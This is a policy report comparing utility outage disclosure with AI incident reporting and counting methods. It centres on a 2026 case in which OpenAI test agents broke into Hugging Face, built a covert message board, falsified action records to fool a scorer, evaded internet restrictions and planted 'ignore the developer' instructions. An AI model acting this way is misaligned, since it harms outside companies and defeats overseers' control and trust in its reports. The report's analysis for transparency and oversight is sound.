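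The two main measures the companies had proposed were the number of customers with at least five interruptions and the number with one lasting at least eight hours. Local governments called these thresholds arbitrary. A household with four outages of seven hours each would spend 28 hours without power and appear in neither count.

The commission kept both thresholds but limited the harm they can do by also requiring companies to report measures with no minimum: SAIDI, SAIFI, the average length of an interruption and the average number of momentary interruptions, all with and without major event days. Users will be able to sort the results by income and by whether an area is urban, suburban or rural. The household with four seven-hour outages will at least be counted in its community's averages. The measures will also cover short interruptions and major events, which Ohio's manufacturers failed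 to get included in their circuit-level reports.

The parties also disagreed about how often the utilities should report. The utilities wanted annual reports, as did one consumer group, which preferred well-checked figures to faster ones. Small businesses asked for monthly reports. The Center for Accessible Technology, a disability group, calculated that reporting twice a year would cut the longest wait between an outage and the report on it from 18 months to nine. The commission chose an annual report with quarterly data updates, but the updates will go to its own staff through a secure file transfer. Regulators will so see newer data than the public, much as the new state laws on AI incidents send reports to officials first.

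San Francisco asked for a measure of how accurate the utilities' outage messages are. The utilities did not object but pointed out that the industry has no standard measure. The commission did require data on the notices customers receive before, during and after an outage. It declined to make utilities say how they will fix circuits with chronic outages, according to *CPUC Adopts New Reliability Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026), a summary by RCRC, an association of rural counties that had pushed for more disclosure.

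The first reports are due in the summer of 2027, so it's too early to know whether the three companies will fill in the template the same way. The requirement ends in August 2036. The existing annual reliability report, which dates from a 1996 decision, will become part of the new report and end on the same day. Unless the commission renews the requirement, California could then have less compulsory outage reporting than it had before the reform.

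California took more than two years to agree on its definitions, and they apply to only three companies. Texas went from a draft to a final rule in less than six months, probably in part because it postponed the hard questions about thresholds and accuracy. Requiring utilities to publish outage data is faster than agreeing on common definitions, but without those definitions utilities keep much of their discretion. CenterPoint, an early adopter of ODIN that is now subject to the Texas rule, still decides how often its map updates and, within whatever limits the commission chooses to enforce, the size below which it leaves outages out.

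## What do AI developers disclose about incidents today, and who decides?

AI developers disclose incidents mainly voluntarily, on terms they mostly set themselves. Three US states also require reports of the most severe events, but those reports are confidential.

The limits of this arrangement became clear in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the attack to anyone, and the public learned about it mainly from voluntary disclosures spread over six weeks.

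### The voluntary channels

The closest counterpart to an outage map is a developer's status page, which shows whether its chatbot and other online services are working. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one. As with an outage map, the company decides how bad a disruption must be to appear. A status page usually lists past disruptions, so people can look them up without having saved copies of the page. But it normally shows which service was affected and not how many users, so outsiders can't calculate anything like customer-hours.

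Status pages also record only problems with availability. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is still online, so its status page would show nothing wrong. OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident did not affect the availability of its products, so it had no reason to post even that incident on its status page.

Developers sometimes publish a write-up of a single incident of harmful behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and explained publicly what had gone wrong. No common rule determines which incidents developers write up.

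Several developers also publish periodic reports on people who misuse their models, for example to develop malware or run covert influence campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed the reports published up to October 2025. OpenAI had issued one every four months over the previous year. Anthropic had issued two in 2025, in March and August, and Google had issued one, in January. Meta's quarterly reports covered its social platforms but not its most capable AI models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish any.

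Misuse reports consist mostly of cases the developer selected. A reader can learn how one group used a model, but not what share of the known cases the report covers. OpenAI's reports include some totals, such as the number of accounts banned, and Anthropic publishes its number of banned accounts separately. The institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

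When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and the results of safety tests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, in a system card or elsewhere, before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The law does not require the card to list incidents. It defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. According to OpenAI (2026), the more capable of the two models it named in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, so it did not have to publish these summaries for that model.

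Developers also share information with each other in confidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't check the claim.

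The Forum would leave near misses and other minor events mainly to voluntary sharing. It argues that an overly broad legal duty would bury important reports among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That may be right, but if members share information only with each other, the public has no record of near misses.

| Channel | Threshold | Timing | Detail | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
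| Status page | Disruptions the developer chooses to post | During the disruption | The service affected and progress on the repair | Public |
| Incident write-up | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Public |
| Misuse report | Cases the developer selects | Every few months, or irregularly | Case descriptions and some totals | Public |
| System card | Developer's choice above a legal minimum | When the developer releases a model | Summaries of tests, with redactions allowed | Public |
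| Frontier Model Forum | Three categories the members agreed on | Continuous | Developer's choice | Other members |

### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of frontier models to report incidents. The laws define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

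All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds)
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
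- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

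This threshold is very high. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not be a critical safety incident if nobody was hurt. But utilities must report some physical attacks and cyber incidents on Form OE-417 even if no customer loses power.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
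| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Annual summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. All frontier developers have the same duty to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties for failing to do so. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, reports about models below the computing threshold.

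The reports can be very short. They must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. California and New York also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas a utility must file a final version of form OE-417.

None of the three states will release individual reports in response to public records requests. Officials will instead send governors and legislators an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If only two or three incidents qualify in a year, the summary may contain little more than the number of incidents.

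Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" itself, much as a utility sets its own update interval, but in New York the state office must agree to it. These summaries are confidential too.

Two provisions could eventually make more information public. New York's office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including information on what followed a critical safety incident. From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor must check compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which does not contain the duty to report incidents. An auditor would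 therefore examine how the developer's framework handles incidents, but need not check that the developer reported every one.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, including in voluntary disclosures. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. New York and Illinois have the same rule. It applies to what developers choose to publish, but doesn't require them to mention an incident.

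The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must report an incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than the American states ask for. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a way to report them, which could reveal many incidents that a developer's own monitoring misses.

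### How the Hugging Face attack became public

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which had reached some internal datasets and credentials. At the time, the company did not know which model the agents used and was still checking whether they had accessed customer data. It later found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

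OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and its staff linked the activity to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. If the clock started on 20 July, that was fast compared with any of the state deadlines. But KQED notes that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, the public might have waited longer for the first notice.

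On 28 July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, according to Fortune (2026). In its update, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on other services during the attack, and "a few" accounts during other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large in scale. In effect, OpenAI applied a reporting threshold. It described the break-in at Hugging Face fairly fully but mentioned the smaller cases only briefly, without naming the services, though it said it would continue to notify their owners directly.

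On 26 August, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation that revealed much more. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

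In July, OpenAI had said the agents were trying to obtain the solutions to their test. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scorer. Anyone who had classified the incident by motive in July would have had to change the classification in August.

The same day, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the summary, OpenAI disclosed that the problem had begun two months before the attack. During training on 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents, and on 26 May an agent gained unauthorised internet access. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. OpenAI fixed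 the faults it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

Some OpenAI employees therefore knew part of the problem about eight weeks before the company's first public statement, and the public did not learn this for three months. The routine channels were unlikely to reveal the problem sooner, because OpenAI's services were working, no outsider had misused a model, and OpenAI was not releasing the model involved. The public could have learned of it in May only from a write-up that OpenAI had no obligation to publish.

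*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) doesn't fill this gap. The researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, which OpenAI had defined as in scope. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of May and June depends on OpenAI's own report.

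### Did the law require a report?

In July, before most of these facts were public, Arnold and Llerena tested the case against the definition the three states share in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Only California's law was in force at the time. The attack caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss, so three of the definition's four categories did not apply. The remaining category, on deceptive models, has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

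Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August findings make deception more plausible. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. In the cases they saw, however, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and is not part of its "controls or monitoring". A regulator could answer that falsified transcripts would mislead anyone who used them to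 monitor the agents.

The law excludes deception that a developer's test was designed to elicit. OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this exception arguably doesn't apply, because as far as they knew the test was not designed to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. OpenAI's August account strengthens their view, because OpenAI reported that agents had already communicated secretly and reached the internet during training, outside any evaluation.

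Arnold and Llerena see **materially increased catastrophic risk** as the hardest element to satisfy. The damage was limited, and they consider the attack far removed from an event that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion of property. They accept that autonomous hacking increases the potential consequences of agents' actions, but add that most capability improvements do too.

The law can also reasonably be read the opposite way. Its test is what an incident demonstrates, not how much damage it caused, and its definition of catastrophic risk mentions autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" for the world in August, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that it did not demonstrate a materially increased risk. But the law doesn't define "materially", so a developer could defend either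 reading, including the one that lets it avoid reporting.

Even if the incident qualified, the deadline would be uncertain. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. If the count starts on 20 July, the deadline is 4 August, and OpenAI had published its first account and two updates by then. If the internal team's observations in late May counted as discovery of a critical safety incident, the deadline would have passed in mid-June, before the attack on Hugging Face. This reading is less likely, because the events in May were milder and might not have qualified on their own. New York's wording is more precise, referring to facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, but it doesn't settle what happens when one team knows something and another doesn't.

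Arnold and Llerena also object that the law makes a developer decide whether a model deceived it and whether the risk has increased before it knows that it has to report, even though officials may need the report to answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures even when nobody has been harmed, a broader duty than the Forum favours.

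The public would have learned little from a compulsory report. If OpenAI filed one with California, the public records exemption keeps it confidential. OpenAI's voluntary account was also much more detailed than the short statement the law requires.

### What investigators learned later

A coalition of state attorneys general soon called on OpenAI for more transparency about the attack, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November.

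California's complaint against OpenAI allows a rare comparison between what a developer knew and what it published. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of the incidents.

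That condition may not hold. In July, OpenAI mentioned "a few" accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations, and it's unclear how the state would count that phrase. The 50 or more undisclosed incidents may also have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Either way, a reader of OpenAI's public posts could not have worked out the proportion.

The lawsuit may not settle whether SB 53 required a report, because the claims Xinhua describes rest on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. It is seeking court orders, repayment of any improper gains, and up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the unfair competition law. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the attorney general considers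 the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security.

OpenAI responded that it was working to address misaligned behaviour by its models and that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If that is true, other developers have probably had similar incidents. The three state laws require developers to report such incidents only if they meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and the public would learn of even those only through an anonymised summary.

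## How would the same choices distort a public record of AI incidents?

In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI set up a process for regularly disclosing cases of its models misbehaving. The process is voluntary because the industry has no explicit disclosure standards, an OpenAI researcher told Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI decides which cases qualify, how soon to publish them and how many events to group into each case. Utilities make much the same decisions about their outage maps, so the effects on the data should be similar. There is also no agreement on what counts as one AI incident, a problem that outages mostly lack.

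### Which incidents get in

An AI developer could set its reporting threshold at a level of severity, harm to someone outside the company, or any harm at all, rather than at a number of customers.

OpenAI seems to have used harm to outsiders as its threshold for disclosure earlier in 2026. In May, some of its agents were working in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found that they could edit DSEWiki, a German wiki, and used it to share answers and ways around restrictions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports the company's reasoning that the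 Hugging Face attack had security consequences for a third party, whereas the wiki episode looked like a research finding.

OpenAI's new process favours disclosure even when the company is unsure whether an incident matters. This lowered its reporting threshold, much as Rocky Mountain Power lowered its own when it began to map outages affecting a single customer. OpenAI published six incidents on 16 September and four more a month later, and a reader can't tell from those numbers whether its models were behaving worse than before.

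Near misses are harder to handle because definitions conflict. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. Under the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), this near miss is a "hazard". It could count as an incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue built from outside submissions, because the definition quoted in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) includes "near harm" events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

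The choice of definition changes the totals considerably. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time of the study, so including hazards raises the total by 58%. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that AIAAIC, another public repository, listed 1,009 incidents and 411 "issues" in September 2024. Including the issues raises that total by 41%.

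These databases collect AI incidents roughly as EAGLE-I collects outages, but they draw mainly on news reports rather than developers' own pages, so an incident usually also has to interest a journalist to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of a shocking chatbot answer in the United States, but poor coverage of a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

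A severity threshold can also miss many small harms with one cause, just as Rocky Mountain Power's old map could have missed a storm whose outages each affected 30 customers. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour. They suggest each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the series would score 4 or 5. EU rules for financial firms deal with this by combining related computer incidents that share a root cause before applying the threshold. Gomez and colleagues found no such provision in California's SB 53.

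### How soon, and in which version

If a developer publishes its incidents late, the most recent months of its record will look too quiet.

Recent incidents in the record may also look too mild. Under OpenAI's process, straightforward cases should appear within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, and these are probably more serious on average. In October, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

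Publishing incidents in batches creates false peaks. The oldest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026 dated from October 2025. A chart by publication date would show all six as a spike in September, even though they occurred over most of a year.

A column labelled "incident date" may mix the dates when incidents happened with the dates when they were disclosed. The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates the Hugging Face attack to 11 July, which its editor inferred from Hugging Face's account of the intrusion. AIID's *AI agent system developers* dates three incidents from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations to 30 July. That is presumably when Anthropic disclosed them, since three intrusions are unlikely to have happened on one day.

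Developers can also change a page after publishing it. OpenAI's post on the Hugging Face attack once opened with a promise to publish a technical report, and OpenAI later put a link to its findings at the top. The update helps readers, but anyone studying what the company said at each stage needs saved copies of the page, just as they would for an outage map.

A record that nobody updates can miss later findings. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), states that the agents stole no customer data. Hugging Face later found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

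### How finely the record divides incidents

A useful AI record would group incidents by model, product and cause instead of by place. It would also separate internal testing from public use and give the number of people affected.

A business might consult incident records to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol is safe enough to work with its files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, the entry for the Hugging Face attack, links the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, to an unidentified OpenAI model that had not been released, and to large language models in general. OpenAI has not said how much each model contributed, so an analyst counting incidents by model would have to assign the attack to both models or guess.

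The business would also need to separate internal testing from public use. Some of the six incidents disclosed in September occurred in training, and one involved an unreleased model. If a developer combines these with failures in its public products, more testing will raise its total, just as better outage detection raises the number of outages a utility logs.

An incident's cause matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Two AI agents might each upload a customer's file to a public website, one because it misunderstood an instruction and the other because it was evading a restriction. The harm is the same, but clearer instructions would fix only the first problem.

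The number of entries often obscures the number of people affected, because one entry can cover one person or many. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 12 matching entries and estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six entries described individual people. Nearly all the estimated harm came from two others, one of them based on OpenAI's figures for how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

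### What counts as one incident?

A power outage is a fairly natural unit because it begins when a fault cuts off the customers behind it and ends when they have power again. Analysts may still disagree about whether a storm is one event or hundreds, but the total customer-hours without power are the same however they group the outages. AI incidents have no equivalent measure that stays the same however analysts group them.

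The Hugging Face attack shows how far the count can vary. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports how many agent actions Hugging Face recovered, and Greenblatt (2026) reports how many agents took part.

| Unit | Count | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 1 | AI Incident Database |
| Break-ins, counting Hugging Face and four accounts on other services | 5 | OpenAI |
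| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 | Greenblatt |
| Agent actions recovered | About 17,600 | Dubach |

All of these counts are valid. An investigator studying how agents recruit one another would want to count agents, while an insurer would probably count break-ins.

It's also unclear when the episode began. The contents page of OpenAI's technical report lists the agents' secret communication in May and an outage they caused in early July under "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident", but someone else could reasonably count those as two further incidents. One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September involved models using the same internal software repository as a message board. If that was the behaviour seen in May, OpenAI treated it as background in August and as an incident a month later.

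One of OpenAI's six incidents covers 27 cases in which an unreleased model slipped instructions into summaries of its own work, including instructions to ignore the developer's messages. Another covers two uploads of files to public websites, one in October and one in January. If each case and upload counted as a separate incident, OpenAI's total could be more than 30.

Public databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. Since *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the AIID has given each incident a number that links all the reports about it, so ten news stories about one crash should count once. It groups repeats with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first case. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that some cases are still hard to count. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families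 of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record this as a single incident or as one incident per family.

The AIID's own entries on AI agents are not consistent:

- Three break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations have three entries, one for each model involved.
- The Hugging Face attack has one entry, which also includes a report that the agents compromised a customer of another company, Modal Labs.
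- Unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during tests at the UK AI Security Institute share a single entry.
- One entry covers 53 instances in which OpenAI agents posted users' images to outside websites.

Each decision is defensible by itself. The three Anthropic break-ins had different targets, for example, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. But a ranking of developers by number of entries would partly reflect the editors' decisions.

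The OECD's monitor tends to split single events into several entries instead. It uses AI to sort news stories and processes them in a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of an old event can become a new entry. The Hugging Face attack has at least two entries besides the one already mentioned. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, so a reader could easily take them for different events.

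Mengesha and colleagues measured this effect for self-harm cases involving chatbots in the United States. The monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Incident totals also differ between databases. On 5 May 2024, AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and the AIID 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Two years later, the OECD's monitor had more than six times as many incidents as the AIID. The databases have different scopes, sources and counting rules, and none of their totals estimates how many incidents happened.

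### Two invented developers

To see how these choices combine, suppose developer A has 400 incidents in a year and developer B has 800, with the same mix of severity.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 360 | 720 |
| Affecting outsiders | 36 | 72 |
| Serious | 4 | 8 |
| All incidents | 400 | 800 |
| Entries published | 400 | 20 |

In a hypothetical case, developer A has 400 incidents and publishes each as a separate entry. Developer B has 800 but publishes only the 80 that are serious or affect outsiders, and it combines every four that share a cause into one entry. B's 20 entries make it look 20 times safer than A, although it had twice as many incidents.

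If a developer has *N* incidents, publishes a share *p* of them and puts *m* in each entry, the number of entries is

*n* = *N* × *p* / *m*.

For B, this is 800 × 0.1 / 4 = 20. A reader can see *n* and might learn *m* if B states how many incidents each entry covers. But to work out *p*, the reader would need to know how many incidents B left out.

Now suppose that the next year B publishes every incident without merging any. Even if it has the same incidents as before, its count rises from 20 to 800, because removing the threshold multiplies the count by ten and ending the merging multiplies it by four. Headlines would presumably say that B's AI was out of control, which gives B a good reason not to publish everything.

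The published records also mislead about severity. For both developers, 1% of incidents are serious, and 1% of A's 400 entries are too. But between two and eight of B's 20 entries (10% to 40%) contain a serious incident, depending on how many of B's eight serious incidents share causes. B therefore appears to have very few incidents but unusually dangerous ones.

Delays in publishing distort the comparison further. If B's incidents are spread evenly over the year and it publishes each entry six months late, only ten of that year's entries will be out by December, and B will look 40 times safer than A.

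B's merging does harm because B applies the threshold first, so merging only shortens the record. If B first combined its 720 minor incidents by cause, some of the groups might be serious enough to publish, as with the fake images.

### Dividing by use

Even a complete count of incidents is hard to interpret without a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts depend on how often people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. For a utility's outages, the number of customers is roughly the right denominator. For AI, the candidates include users, conversations and agent-hours (the number of agents multiplied by the hours they run).

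Suppose A has 20 million users, 100 million conversations and 10 million agent-hours in the year, while B has 40 million users, 1 billion conversations and 5 million agent-hours.

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Which looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published entries | 400 | 20 | B, by 20 times |
| All incidents | 400 | 800 | A, by 2 times |
| Incidents per million users | 20 | 20 | Neither |
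| Incidents per million conversations | 4 | 0.8 | B, by 5 times |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 40 | 160 | A, by 4 times |

The right denominator depends on the incident. It makes sense to count bad medical advice per conversation and break-ins by agents per agent-hour. Neither developer should divide its incidents in internal testing by its public conversations, because more customer conversations don't make testing safer.

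The self-harm study is a real example of the denominator changing the conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and about 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of failures rose by about 70% while their share fell from 60% to 33%.

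These figures are rough because they rest on OpenAI's data about its own users and models, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability to their finding that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and about 10% to the possibility that harm per conversation had risen. In the remaining 32%, the direction was unclear.

Developers hold most of the data needed for denominators, and the figures they publish aren't comparable. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic has reported "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000 of the interactions it studied. These rates measure different problems, one as a share of users and the other as a share of interactions, so readers can't use them to tell which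 company's chatbot is safer.

### Which conclusions survive

Whatever choices shape a public record, it can still show that a kind of event is possible. One well-documented entry is enough to establish that AI agents can break into another company without being instructed to, however many similar events remain unpublished. But if a developer's record contains no such event, the developer may have had none, missed one or left one out.

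An incomplete record can also support a minimum count, provided that someone has removed the duplicates. The Hugging Face attack and the three Anthropic break-ins, for example, are at least four cases. The 77 entries on self-harm in the OECD's monitor don't establish that there were at least 77 cases, because some may be duplicates.

Counts of the worst incidents may also remain accurate if every developer's reporting threshold is low enough to include them. A and B both publish all their serious incidents, so a reader could correctly count four at A and eight at B, but only if each of B's merged entries gives the number of serious incidents it covers. The developers must also have detected the incidents and had time to publish them, which can take months, as OpenAI's two late "critical" incidents show.

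Incident rates and rankings of developers would be unreliable. Developers that publish under different rules can rank in any order, as A and B did, and dividing incident counts by use won't correct for incidents missing from the record. The percentage of published incidents that are serious is equally unreliable, because it depends partly on the threshold for publication.

A public record can show a real trend only if the reporting rule stays the same. Stable biases then largely cancel when an analyst compares two periods, as Mengesha and colleagues argue. If B kept its threshold and its way of merging and went from 20 entries to 30, that would be some evidence of a real increase, provided B also looked for incidents as hard as before and had a similar mix of minor and serious ones. OpenAI changed its rule in September 2026, so comparing its published incidents from before and after that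 month reveals almost nothing about its models.

People outside the companies don't know how large the distortion is in practice, because they don't know how many incidents the companies have not published. The factor of 40 comes from invented numbers. The true factor could be much smaller or larger, and it surely differs between developers.

California's complaint against OpenAI suggests that some incidents go unpublished, and other evidence points the same way. Independent researchers found at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports more than ten undisclosed sites and says that the behaviour did not amount to hacking, so a threshold based on break-ins would have excluded it. METR has documented dozens of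 further incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder. These findings show that the public record has gaps, but not what share of incidents is missing.

Other fields can estimate what share of incidents gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. At least ten systems besides the main one supplied reports, so outsiders had several sources to compare. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse AI developers' internal records. An agent that misbehaves inside a closed test may leave no trace outside those records.

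## Do AI developers have the same reasons to disclose as utilities?

The completeness of a voluntary record depends largely on what its publisher gains by reporting incidents. A utility mostly publishes outages that the affected customers have already noticed, and doing so saves it work. An AI developer often has to decide whether to disclose an incident that nobody outside the company knows about, and disclosure may lead to lawsuits or drive customers away.

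### Who already knows

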